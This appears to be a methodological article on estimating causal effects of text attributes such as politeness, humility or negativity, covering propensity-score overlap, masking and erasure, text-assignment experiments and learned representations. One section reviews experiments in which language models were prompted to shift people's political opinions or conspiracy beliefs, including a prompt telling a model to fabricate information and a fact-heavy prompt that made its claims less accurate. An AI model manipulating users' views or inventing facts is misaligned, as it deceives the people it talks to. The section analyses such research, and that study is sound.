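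The method for estimating g also mattered. Logistic regression worked as well as the paper's preferred method, but a nearest-neighbour method, which the paper's theorem allows in large samples, gave coverage between 0% and 39%. The simulation was an easy case for logistic regression, because with one yes-or-no confounder there are only two true propensity scores, and a logistic curve can fit both exactly. Propensity scores for real texts are unlikely to be so easy to fit.

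Gui and Veitch also applied the estimator to politeness in consumer finance complaints. Polite complaints were 3.8 points less likely to get a timely reply, but the estimated effect of politeness was a gain of 20.0 points (confidence interval 17.1 to 22.9). A positive effect matches intuition, as they note, but one this large is harder to accept. If both figures are right, the polite complaints would, if written impolitely, have had a timely reply rate 24 points below that of the complaints that really were impolite. Such a large gap needs to be explained by what polite customers complain about.

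### How much overlap a representation can leave

If the predicted outcomes still contain information about politeness, the TI-estimator has a milder form of the original problem. Neubrander and colleagues show how to detect this leakage in any representation of a text.

Let e be the propensity score given the representation. The best possible guess about whether a text has the attribute picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. Let R be the average of that probability over all texts, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. Each text with a score between a and 1 − a adds at least a to the total before averaging, so

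R ≥ a × Pr(a ≤ e ≤ 1 − a), and therefore Pr(a ≤ e ≤ 1 − a) ≤ R / a.

Suppose R is 1% and the researcher wants scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Then at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the documents are usable. Among 1,000 complaints, the best classifier misclassifies 10 on average. Each usable complaint has at least a 10% chance of being misclassified, so it adds at least 0.1 to that average, and there can be at most 100 of them.

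The bound is useful in practice because no classifier can have an error rate below R. A researcher who trains one and finds a 1% error rate on new texts knows that at most about 10% of texts are usable. A high error rate is less informative, since the classifier may be poor.

A low R can have more than one cause, however. Neubrander and colleagues compare it with R*, the lowest error rate possible when predicting the attribute from the true confounders alone. If R is below R*, the representation contains the attribute itself, and the positivity failure is only apparent. If R is above R*, the representation has lost some of the confounding information. But R* can't be observed, so an R of 1% might also mean that the true confounders nearly determine the attribute. In that case, a better representation wouldn't help.

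### Removing the words that define the attribute

If a word list defines the attribute, the analyst can keep it out of the representation by first removing the listed words from the text. This is called *deletion masking*, and it turns "Please refund the fee" into "refund the fee".

Neubrander and colleagues prove that this preserves positivity if the masked text carries no further information about the attribute once we know B. The propensity score given any representation of the masked text is then an average of the scores given B, as it was for Gui and Veitch's pair. If the scores given B all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so do these averages.

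The condition fails if the remaining text reveals that words were deleted. Deleting "grateful" from "I would be grateful if you could reply" leaves "I would be if you could reply", which clearly came from a polite sentence. Ignoring word order makes such deletions harder to detect. The guarantee also covers only positivity, which a representation that ignored the text completely would satisfy while leaving all the confounding in place.

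Neubrander and colleagues first tested deletion with a *topic model*, which describes each document as a mixture of topics (groups of words that tend to occur together). They simulated documents with 18 ordinary topics, some of them confounders, using settings taken from a collection of Associated Press articles. Each document also had words from either a treatment topic or a control topic, and which of the two it had determined the attribute. The true effect was 0.5. In the table, "regression" predicts the outcome from the topics and the attribute, and "weighting" gives more weight to documents whose attribute value was unlikely given their topics.

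| Adjustment | Scores outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias, regression | Bias, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| All 20 topics | 99.98% | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| 18 topics, after deletion | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| All 20 topics, after erasure | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.110 |

*Erasure*, in the last row, is an alternative to masking. The researcher builds a representation from the full text and then uses LEACE to remove everything that a linear formula could use to predict the attribute. This gives the best overlap in the table but exactly as much bias as no adjustment, so anyone who judged the methods by their propensity scores alone would choose the worst one. The bias remains because a confounder predicts the attribute by definition, so erasing whatever predicts the attribute erases the confounders too. For example, if customers with mortgages are less polite, then the product predicts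 politeness, and LEACE removes the information about the product. After erasure, the two groups have the same average representation, so a linear regression has no difference to adjust for and returns the plain difference in means.

Deletion suits topic models, which ignore word order, but a language model uses order and context. Neubrander and colleagues therefore replace each listed word with a blank marker, a method they call *replacement masking*. The marker can itself reveal the attribute, for example if polite complaints contain one blank and impolite complaints contain none. To address this, they train the model on masked texts and then apply it to the original ones. The listed words don't appear during this training, so the model doesn't learn to use them as a shortcut to the attribute.

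They prove that this can preserve positivity in cases where applying the model to masked texts would not, but they have no general guarantee. They use DistilBERT, which had already learned a good deal about words like "please" from its original training. They also penalise the model for propensity scores outside 0.1–0.9 and adjust the penalty during training, aiming for 90% of texts inside that range.

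The test used about 13,500 products from Amazon's health and personal care section. For each product, Neubrander and colleagues joined the reviews into one text, and they kept only texts whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative. They simulated outcomes that depended on this sentiment and on what the reviews were about. These are the average biases over 100 simulations:

| Outcome | Confounding | No adjustment | TextCause | TI-estimator | Masking |
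|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Low | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.051 | 0.029 |
| Yes or no | High | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| Continuous | Low | 0.606 | 0.522 | −0.107 | −0.043 |
| Continuous | High | 1.060 | 0.778 | −0.161 | −0.067 |

The figures for the TI-estimator come from a version that drops texts with extreme scores. The TI-estimator had less bias than masking in the second row, but its estimates varied so much between simulations that its average squared error was more than twice as large. Masking had the lowest average squared error in three of the four settings and came a close second in the other.

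The TI-estimator's propensity scores were exactly 0 or 1 for at least 85% of texts and between 0.1 and 0.9 for only 2% to 6%. This is good evidence that the attribute can leak into the two predicted outcomes. But the extreme scores may be partly due to the random forest that Neubrander and colleagues used to estimate them. A random forest is a flexible method that can return exactly 0 or 1, and Gui and Veitch had got poor results from flexible methods and good ones from smooth methods.

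With masking, 87% to 98% of scores were inside the range, but the penalty was set to produce about that share. Without the penalty, the share was 16% to 27%, but the squared error was usually about the same. No score was exactly 0 or 1 in that case either. Since 87% of the texts were positive, many of the true scores may well be above 0.9. The share inside a fixed range is therefore a weak measure of success, and the simulated biases are better evidence for masking.

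In a study of 8,000 real complaints, Neubrander and colleagues compared hedging words with confident ones. Complaints with more hedging were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely reply. Masking reduced the difference to 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points less likely to 2.3 points more likely. They conclude that hedging has no effect, although the interval also allows for a modest one.

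These results are for attributes that a word list can define. Neubrander and colleagues say the same logic applies to other attributes, such as politeness or confidence, if the analyst can find and remove the cues that define them. This requirement is demanding. Nearly every sentence of the humble argument for gun control expresses humility, so removing all the cues would leave little text to represent. The removed words may also contain confounders. For example, "I'm not sure how best to handle it" is both humble and vague about policy.

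The penalty on extreme scores needs no word list, so Neubrander and colleagues also tried it alone, on unmasked texts. It kept 76% to 90% of scores in range. The squared error was lower than with no adjustment in every setting, but higher than with full masking in three of the four. The penalty applies whether a score is extreme because of "please" or because of the product. If it is too strong, it will suppress confounders just as erasure does.

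### Changing the question

None of these methods helps with a real failure, where texts of some kind always or never have the attribute. The researcher can then ask about a smaller change. An average treatment effect compares a world where every complaint is polite with a world where none is. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes multiplying the *odds* of treatment by a chosen number δ. A propensity score π then becomes

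q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a score of 25% rises to 33% and a score of 5% rises to 7.3%. Scores of 0 and 1 don't change, so the effect never depends on an outcome that can't occur. This is a *stochastic intervention*, because it changes the probability of treatment without fixing who gets it. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) describes not needing positivity as a particular benefit of the approach. The approach still requires unconfoundedness and consistency.

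Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of three kinds of complaint, one of which comes from a charity whose template always says "please". The table doubles the odds of politeness (δ = 2), with invented reply rates:

| Complaint | Polite now | Polite after | Reply if impolite | Reply if polite | Reply rate now | Reply rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25% | 40% | 40% | 52% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
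| Bank account | 50% | 67% | 60% | 66% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Charity template | 100% | 100% | unknown | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The overall reply rate rises from 62.0% to 62.9%, which we can calculate without the unknown figure. The average treatment effect depends on that figure and could be anywhere from −0.7 to 32.7 points. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) is about incremental effects within groups, such as the 1.8 points for mortgages, and uses the same two starting scores as an illustration.

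Incremental effects also clarify the overlap-weighted effect from the previous section. When δ is slightly above 1, the score rises by about (δ − 1) × π × (1 − π), which is proportional to the overlap weight. The overlap-weighted effect is therefore the average effect on the texts that a small increase in the odds would switch. If campaigns became slightly more negative in this way, turnout among viewers of the changed ads would fall by 7.4 points.

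Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are usually more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how replies would change if customers became somewhat more likely to be polite than they are now. They are less useful for deciding what a particular customer should write.

They also do not fix an apparent failure of positivity. If the researcher adjusts for the whole text, every score is 0 or 1, so no score changes and the estimated effect is zero for every δ, however much politeness matters. A representation that leaks the attribute causes a milder version of this error. Doubling the odds moves a score of 0.99 only to 0.995, so hardly any texts switch and the effect looks tiny. The researcher has to remove the attribute from the adjustment variables before estimating the effect.

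Wibisono and Wang apply a stochastic intervention to the texts themselves. Each course description gets a score for how strongly it displays a feature, such as the share of raters who would call it formal. Turning the feature on makes high-scoring descriptions more common, and turning it off makes low-scoring ones more common. Suppose three equally common descriptions of similar courses have formality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and attract 30, 40 and 50 students. The average enrolment is 34.7 with weights proportional to the score and 45.3 with weights proportional to one minus the score, so formality lowers average enrolment by 10.7 students.

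Wibisono and Wang keep every score away from 0 and 1, so every description contributes to both sides of the comparison and overlap is built into the definition of the effect. But the weights apply to whole descriptions, so if the formal descriptions are also longer, the difference of 10.7 students includes the effect of length, as a natural effect would.

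## Experiments that assign texts to readers

The adjustments described so far start from existing texts. An experimenter can choose the texts and decide who reads them. In the gun-control example, random assignment made the two groups of readers alike but left the texts different, and using many texts doesn't change that by itself. If customers with simple problems tend to write more politely, clerks who are randomly assigned complaints may still answer the polite ones sooner because those problems are simpler.

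### What random assignment leaves to assumption

Fong and Grimmer list four assumptions under which the plain difference in average response measures the effect of an attribute. As before, Z is the attribute and B is the rest of the text.

1. A reader's response depends only on the text that this reader gets, and not on what other readers get.
2. Which text a reader gets is unrelated to that reader's potential outcomes, and every text has some chance of being read.
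3. There is some set of features B that, together with Z, fixes the average response to a text. Every value of B occurs both with and without the attribute.
4. Either B is independent of Z, or B makes no difference to the average response at a given value of Z.

Their proposition is that, under these assumptions, the difference in means, E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0], equals the isolated effect for the whole collection. The first three assumptions make this difference equal to the natural effect. The two effects are the same if B is independent of Z, because texts with and without the attribute then have the same mix of B. They are also the same if B doesn't affect the response.

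Randomisation ensures that the second assumption holds but does not ensure the fourth, which the campaign advertisements violate. Fong and Grimmer compare the fourth assumption to observational researchers' assumption that they have omitted no important variable.

The fourth assumption cannot apply to every conceivable feature of a text, because no collection of texts could satisfy it. Fong and Grimmer show this with an artificial feature. Such a feature can be made by copying the labels that mark which texts have the attribute, then switching 20% of the labels in each group. If the attribute raises the average response from 50 to 60 and the groups are equally large, texts with the copied label average 58 and the others average 52. The copied label appears to affect the response because it is correlated with the attribute.

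If we switch labels at random, the copy doesn't violate the assumption, because it doesn't help predict the response once we know whether a text has the attribute. To fix the example, we can switch the labels of the least effective fifth of the texts with the attribute and the most effective fifth of those without it. The copy then predicts the response even among texts with the same value of Z. We can construct such a feature for any collection in which some texts work better than others.

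The fourth assumption must therefore concern one particular B, and the third is needed to guarantee that a suitable B exists. A critic of an experiment should name a feature that is conceptually distinct from the attribute, correlated with it and likely to affect readers. Fong and Grimmer advise looking first at common features with a plausible influence, because rare ones can't distort the estimate much. For example, a feature that raises the reply rate by 10 points, and appears in 5% of polite complaints and 1% of other complaints, shifts the estimate by only 0.4 points.

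### One text per condition

Most political scientists use very few texts. In a typical *vignette experiment*, researchers write a short description of a situation in two versions, with and without the attribute, and show each participant one of them. Fong and Grimmer's review of 51 articles shows how common the resulting problems are:

| Type of experiment | Articles | Risk of aliasing | One text per condition | Both |
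|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

These percentages correspond to 29 articles at risk of aliasing, 47 with one text per condition and 27 with both problems. Conjoint experiments avoid aliasing because a computer varies the attributes independently, but they usually express each value of an attribute in the same words every time.

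Fong and Grimmer's example of aliasing is a 2016 experiment by Ali Valenzuela and Melissa Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity raise turnout. The comparison text asked people to recycle. Only the text with the identity appeal encouraged people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, and only the comparison text was about the environment. Measuring these differences doesn't help, because each coincides perfectly with the appeal. The researchers could count them as part of the treatment, but they would then learn little about theories of identity.

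A pair of texts that differ only in the attribute avoids aliasing, but it gives only a *local* effect, E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)], for the single b that the two texts share. With the turnout figures from the campaign example, a researcher who happened to write ads about policy would find that attacks lower turnout by 11 points, while one who wrote about something else would find that they lower it by 5 points. To apply either result to other ads, the researcher would have to assume that the effect of attacks doesn't depend on the rest of the ad.

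Recruiting more readers doesn't solve either problem. Suppose the average ratings of texts with the same value of the attribute have a standard deviation of 6 points because of other features unrelated to the attribute. If each condition has one independently written text, the difference between conditions has a standard deviation of 6 × √2 = 8.5 points around the true effect, even with a million readers. With 50 texts per condition, the standard deviation falls to 6 × √(2/50) = 1.2 points. If the other features are related to the attribute, the difference is still biased even when averaged over many texts, and the researcher has to measure those features and adjust for them.

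### Many texts per condition

Fong and Grimmer applied this in an experiment on the Hong Kong protests, which began in 2019 over a law allowing extradition to mainland China. They asked whether Americans become more willing to help the protesters after learning that the United States made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law.

Speeches in Congress often combine this point with others, so Fong and Grimmer wrote six other arguments: the protesters' bravery, China's mistreatment of its own citizens, the American flags at the protests, the threat China poses to the United States, Hong Kong's economy and political system, and China's violation of its treaty with Britain. Texts with the commitment also contained one or two of these arguments, while texts without it contained two or three. If every text had the same number of arguments, including the commitment would always mean leaving out another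 argument.

The commitment argument had 100 versions. Some name the law and others call it a bill. Some date it to 1992, others to "27 years ago" or to George H. W. Bush's presidency. The versions also differ on whether the law protects Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy, its right to govern itself or a combination of these. Combining these versions with variants of the other arguments gave 555,660 possible texts. Each participant read one randomly assembled text and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The table gives effects in points, with standard errors in brackets.

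| | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,983 | 2,072 |
| Effect of the commitment | 5.2 (1.7) | 2.7 (1.2) |
| Effect after adjusting for dates | 4.7 (1.8) | 2.5 (1.2) |

None of the other six arguments had a statistically significant effect in either run. The commitment's effect was half as large in the second run, but chance could easily produce that difference (2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1).

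In the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, a flaw that the second run corrected. Even so, the effects of the other arguments make it unlikely that participants were just responding to a longer case. The regression includes all seven arguments, so each estimate is the effect of adding that argument to a text. Adding one of the other six changed support by −0.6 points on average in the first run and −0.4 in the second.

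Fong and Grimmer adjust for dates to answer an objection they raise. Many of the texts mention dates in the late 1980s or early 1990s, which might remind readers of a time when America was dominant or make the promise seem long-standing. Texts with such dates were 24 percentage points more likely to contain the commitment in the first run and 22 points more likely in the second. They also got slightly higher ratings, though neither run's difference in ratings is significant at the 5% level. Adjusting for dates hardly changes the estimated effect of the commitment. With a single pair of texts, Fong and Grimmer would have needed a new experiment to check this.

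But all 100 versions say that the law protects freedom, autonomy or self-government, so the experiment can't show what a commitment without any appeal to liberty would do. Fong and Grimmer could reply that protecting Hong Kong's liberty was the commitment, in which case the appeal is part of the attribute.

### Real messages: Trump's tweets

Researchers who study messages from actual politicians can't vary the wording, but they often have many texts. From February to October 2017, the polling company YouGov asked people to rate Donald Trump's tweets from "Great" to "Terrible", and converted the ratings of Democrats, Independents and Republicans into separate scores from −200 to 200. Fong and Grimmer used an algorithm to find five recurring themes in two thirds of the tweets. They then estimated the effects of these themes in the remaining third, which contained 752 tweets. These are the results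 for two of the themes:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a tweet with none of the themes | −77 | 2 | 99 |
| Effect of attacking the media or Hillary Clinton | −45 | −32 | −19 |
| The same, after adjusting for sentiment | −34 | −27 | −15 |
| Effect of the anthem protests and other symbolic topics | +18 | +23 | +17 |

All these effects are statistically significant. Fong and Grimmer are surprised that Republicans dislike the attacks, and suggest that Trump's idiosyncrasies may be liabilities even among his own voters. But Republicans would still give an attack with no other theme a score of about 80, far above the middle of the scale. And a lower rating for a tweet doesn't show that it reduces his support.

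The assumptions are harder to defend here than in the Hong Kong experiment. Fong and Grimmer concede that the first is strong, because people who rated one tweet had probably seen other tweets and news coverage of them. They see no sign that YouGov chose who saw a tweet by guessing who would like it, so the second is plausible.

For the fourth assumption, Fong and Grimmer check one possible confounder, sentiment. Tweets attacking the media or Clinton were 27 percentage points less likely to have positive sentiment, and positive tweets got higher ratings from all three groups. Adjusting for sentiment reduces the effect of the attacks by a quarter among Democrats and a fifth among Republicans. This adjustment seems to conflict with their advice not to adjust for the tone of a negative advertisement, since hostile words are arguably part of an attack. The conflict matters little here, because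 the effect is clearly negative with or without the adjustment. The events that prompted a tweet are a more serious possible confounder. Trump may have attacked the media mostly after unwelcome stories, and a tweet that reminds readers of such a story could get a lower rating even without the attack.

### Writing and editing

Tierney and colleagues produced matched texts by having one group of people edit another group's arguments. They taught the writers what intellectual humility is and asked them to argue about gun control, climate change or immigration either with humility or without it. This produced 176 humble texts and 167 arrogant ones. The editors received the same training and rewrote the texts to reverse the humility while keeping everything else the same. Each original had at least one edited version. Finally, 1,400 evaluators produced 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts.

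For each original, the estimator subtracts the average rating of the arrogant versions from that of the humble ones, then averages these differences over all the originals. Suppose a good argument, originally humble, is rated 3.0 for persuasiveness, and its one arrogant edit is rated 3.2. A bad argument, originally arrogant, is rated 2.0, and its four humble edits are rated 1.8 each. Humility lowers persuasiveness by 0.2 in both sets. Pooling all seven texts would give an average of 2.04 for the humble ones and 2.6 for the arrogant ones, a gap of 0.56, mostly because four of the five humble texts make the bad argument.

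Tierney and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased if each edit reverses the attribute without changing B and evaluators receive texts at random. Researchers don't need to know what B contains, because it is the same in both versions and cancels in the subtraction. If every original has exactly one edit, B is also independent of Z across the set of texts. Fong and Grimmer's fourth assumption then holds by construction, and a simple difference in means is enough.

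The evaluators gave the following ratings on five-point scales:

| Rating | Effect of humility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to the evaluator | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Author enjoyable to talk to | +0.03 | 0.07 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 |

Humility clearly makes an argument seem less aggressive. It also seems to make the argument less informative and persuasive, but these effects are much smaller and wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six outcomes. Tierney and colleagues conclude that humility may not be the best strategy against polarisation. Their evidence is limited because evaluators rated how persuasive a text was, and the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. They also point out that humility may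 work differently in a conversation than in a single statement.

The design's weak point is the assumption that editors leave B unchanged. Tierney and colleagues give an edited version of the arrogant argument for gun control from the first section. It keeps the vivid phrase "weapons of murder", but it asks for gun control "soon" instead of "immediately", which weakens the demand, and it has 38 words instead of 25.

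Some editing errors cancel out. If edited texts read a little worse than originals, humility will look too good when the original was humble and too bad when it was arrogant. The writers produced nearly equal numbers of humble and arrogant originals, so these errors almost offset each other. But errors don't cancel when they come from a change that always accompanies humility. Adding "I'm no expert, but" makes a text longer and deleting it makes the text shorter, so the humble version tends to be longer whichever came first. Similarly, if editors soften a demand when they add humility and strengthen it when they remove humility, the humble version will tend to have the weaker demand.

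Tierney and colleagues had evaluators rate the humility of the texts from 0 to 100. They dropped the edits that had moved humility in the wrong direction, about 6%, and then the originals that had no edits left. The effects in the table come from the remaining 6,195 evaluations of 1,682 texts. This check shows that the editors changed humility, but it doesn't rule out other changes. Because the two versions can be read side by side, independent readers could easily rate each one for the strength of its demand and the number of reasons it gives. Researchers could then drop pairs that differ or adjust for the differences. Tierney and colleagues also use the paired comparison as the benchmark for testing statistical estimators on these texts, so an error in the editing would affect those tests too.

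### Persuasion by AI: randomising the prompt

In recent experiments on persuasion by AI, a language model writes the texts during a conversation, and the researchers control only its instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, which called for strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting many facts. When the prompt called for many facts, the conversations moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

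They then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call *information density*. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They conclude that information density is a key mechanism behind AI's persuasiveness.

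The experiments randomised the prompt, not the number of claims. The stated reason for comparing averages for each prompt is that random prompts create "exogenous variation in both information density and persuasion". They do, and the comparison shows that the prompt for facts causes both more claims and more persuasion. To show that the claims cause the persuasion, the prompt has to serve as an instrument for the number of claims. This requires the exclusion restriction again, that the prompt affects opinions only through that number. But a prompt to tell stories or to begin by listening changes much more than the number of claims.

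The prompt for facts also made the models less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims caused the gain in persuasion by telling a model to fabricate information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the prompts may also have changed how long, confident or attentive the replies were.

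Another of their results suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose the replies of open-source models. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims explain about 0.35 points of the gain. Each claim may persuade more when a model makes few of them, but its effect would have to be almost seven times as large to explain the whole gain.

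A later experiment came closer to manipulating the amount of information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned some people to an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as human debaters. Its replies fell from 294 words to 55 on average, and its response time rose from under a second to 92 seconds. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive. The limits on length and speed together caused this loss, but we can't tell how much of it came from having fewer claims, because length, speed and the number of claims all changed at once.

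To support their explanation, they show that the number of claims correlates closely with persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and predicts it better than the number of words does. Nobody randomised the number of claims in these comparisons either. A person interested in the topic may draw more claims out of the persuader and also be readier to change their mind. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might add a little, more claims might raise the chance of including one that persuades the person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

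Removing facts from a text, like adding them, tends to change its other attributes too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the ordinary version, but by 3.8 when the prompt told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Under that prompt, the model made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It also cited fewer sources, told more stories and appealed more to empathy. The researchers concede that the prompt removes "a bundle of co-occurring features".

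Another of their prompts, which told the model to be brief, halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. Belief nevertheless fell by 2.7 points more than in the ordinary version (95% interval −1.5 to 6.9). If each claim had lowered belief by 0.30 points here too, then with 8.5 fewer claims the brief version would have lowered belief by 2.6 points less than the ordinary one, a difference outside that interval. The 0.30 figure comes from political issues in Britain and may not apply to conspiracy theories in America. The brief replies also contained less rapport-building, and a gain from that change could have hidden a loss from having fewer facts. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion.

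The same prompt also doesn't always produce the same amount of an attribute. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that reused the 2025 prompt for persuasion with a newer model and a subset of the same issues. The newer model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 across the earlier study's conditions. The change of model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison wasn't controlled. "The effect of the information prompt" can therefore refer to different treatments in different years.

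Researchers could randomise information density itself by writing single messages and having editors add or remove facts, as Tierney and colleagues did with humility. Removing facts makes a message shorter unless filler replaces them, so researchers would have to choose between the two. Costello and colleagues suggest varying the amount of evidence separately from its selection, sourcing and framing. Such edits are practical for single messages, and one tailored message in their second study had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. They are harder in a conversation, because editing one message can change the user's reply and everything that follows.

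## Adjusting for the rest of the text with learned representations

Most researchers work with texts that nobody edited, so they have to adjust for whatever else differs between texts with and without the attribute. They do this with a *representation*, a list of numbers that stands in for B. The simplest kind is a *bag of words*, which counts how often each word occurs. An *embedding*, which comes from a language model, usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers and also reflects word order and context.

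A representation v has to satisfy two conditions. The first, which Neubrander and colleagues call *outcome sufficiency*, is that among texts with the same v, any remaining differences in B don't affect the average potential outcomes. The second is positivity given v. In the example of how a complaint's politeness affects replies, v should record whether the complaint is about a mortgage, if that affects both politeness and replies, but not whether it contains "please".

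Both words help predict which complaints are polite, so an algorithm can't use prediction alone to determine which one to keep. A rich embedding tends to keep both, while a weak one leaves *omitted-variable bias*, the error from failing to adjust for a confounder, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* points out.

### TextCause

TextCause (Pryzant et al., 2021) is an early attempt at this. It takes a set of texts, an outcome for each text, rough labels for the attribute, and any other recorded variables C, such as the product.

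The first stage is the relabelling from the complaints study, in which a classifier moves some texts labelled "impolite" into the polite group. It never moves texts the other way, because word lists miss many polite texts but rarely mark an impolite one as polite.

The second stage predicts outcomes. DistilBERT turns each text into a vector v of 768 numbers, and two formulas predict the outcome from v and C. One formula trains on texts with the attribute and the other on texts without it. The network also practises guessing hidden words, which helps v to retain general information about the text. The estimate is the average difference between the two predictions:

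estimate = (1/n) × sum over texts of [Q(1, v, C) − Q(0, v, C)].

The idea is that a vector must contain the confounders if it predicts the outcome well. The method relies on the same three assumptions as Pryzant and colleagues' proof about intent and perception. Unlike Gui and Veitch's TI-estimator, it has no second step to correct poor predictions.

Pryzant and colleagues tested it on 17,000 Amazon music reviews. They simulated clicks so that a positive review raised the chance of a click by 8 to 19 percentage points. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true effects across eight settings, using labels from a word list.

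| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.58 |
| Adjusting for product type | 4.43 |
| The same, with corrected labels | 2.51 |
| Adjusting for the text, original labels | 2.39 |
| TextCause (corrected labels and text) | 0.37 |

Adjusting for product type, the true confounder, made the estimate worse. Wrong labels shrink the estimate and confounding had inflated it, so removing the confounding left only the shrinkage.

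TextCause may have benefited from a similar cancellation. In one pair of settings, stronger confounding raised the unadjusted estimate by 0.8 points and the TextCause estimate by 0.9, while the true effect rose by only 0.1. The other three pairs show the same pattern. If TextCause had removed the confounding, its estimate should have moved about as little as the true effect. The TextCause estimate is also slightly above the true effect in all four settings with strong confounding, although Pryzant and colleagues say the methods that adjust for text always shrank the effect.

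The method also needs fairly accurate labels. When fewer than 90% were correct, simpler methods could do better, and below 80% every method quickly got worse.

In the complaints study, relabelling alone had raised the estimated effect of politeness from 4.0 to 9.6 points. Adjusting for the text as well, which completes TextCause, raised it only to 10.3 (standard error 2.1). Adjusting for the text without relabelling gave 6.3, so most of the increase seems to come from relabelling. Pryzant and colleagues built the sample by pairing each complaint that got a timely reply with a similar one that didn't. The effect in percentage points can be quite different among all complaints, because the share of timely replies differs.

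### The isolated-effect estimator

Lin and colleagues' estimator accepts any representation v, and they provide a way to calculate how much the information v omits could distort the estimate. The estimator is for texts whose readers were assigned at random, with a codebook function that is known and accurate.

The analyst trains one model to predict the attribute from v, which gives the propensity score e(v), and another to predict the outcome, g(Z, v). With the whole collection as the target distribution, the estimate is

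average of [g(1, v) − g(0, v)] + average of w × [Y − g(Z, v)],

where w is 1/e(v) for texts with the attribute and −1/(1 − e(v)) for texts without it. For the treated-only effect, the first average covers only texts with the attribute, and the weights change to match. The second term corrects errors in the predicted outcomes, so the estimator is *doubly robust*: it is unbiased if either the propensity scores or the outcome predictions are right. This offers no protection against a confounder missing from v, because both models then lack it.

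To measure that danger, Lin and colleagues use two quantities. *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error of the outcome predictions. *Overlap*, ν², is the average squared weight, which is large when propensity scores are close to 0 or 1. Smaller is better for both. They adapt a general result on omitted variables to show that

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

The analyst has to choose C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted features matter. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted features would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including them would raise ν².

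In the campaign advertisement example, suppose an analyst wants the whole-collection effect but ignores policy focus, and records turnout as yes or no for each viewer.

| | Policy focus ignored | Policy focus included |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of negativity | −10.7 points | −8.0 points |
| σ² | 0.2415 | 0.2400 |
| ν² | 4.17 | 5.21 |
| Robustness value | 0.106 | 0.072 |

Policy focus explains only 0.6% of the remaining variation in turnout, so C_Y is √0.006, or 0.078. Including it raises ν² by 25%, so C_D is √0.25, or 0.5. The bound is then 0.491 × 2.04 × 0.078 × 0.5 = 0.039, or 3.9 points, and the actual bias is 2.7 points.

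The table also shows the *fidelity-overlap trade-off*. A richer representation predicts outcomes better but makes the weights more extreme. The effect on the weights is small here, but if v encoded the attribute so strongly that every score was 0.01 or 0.99, ν² would be 101.

The *robustness value* in the last row is the size of the estimate divided by σν. If C_Y × C_D is smaller than this value, omitted features can't have reversed the sign of the effect. In the example, the product is 0.039 and the robustness value is 0.106, so the analyst who ignored policy focus at least has the right sign.

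Lin and colleagues also use robustness values to compare representations, which is riskier. A high value means that reversing the estimate's sign would take a lot of omitted information, not that the representation has omitted little. In the table, the biased estimate has the higher value because confounding made the estimate larger.

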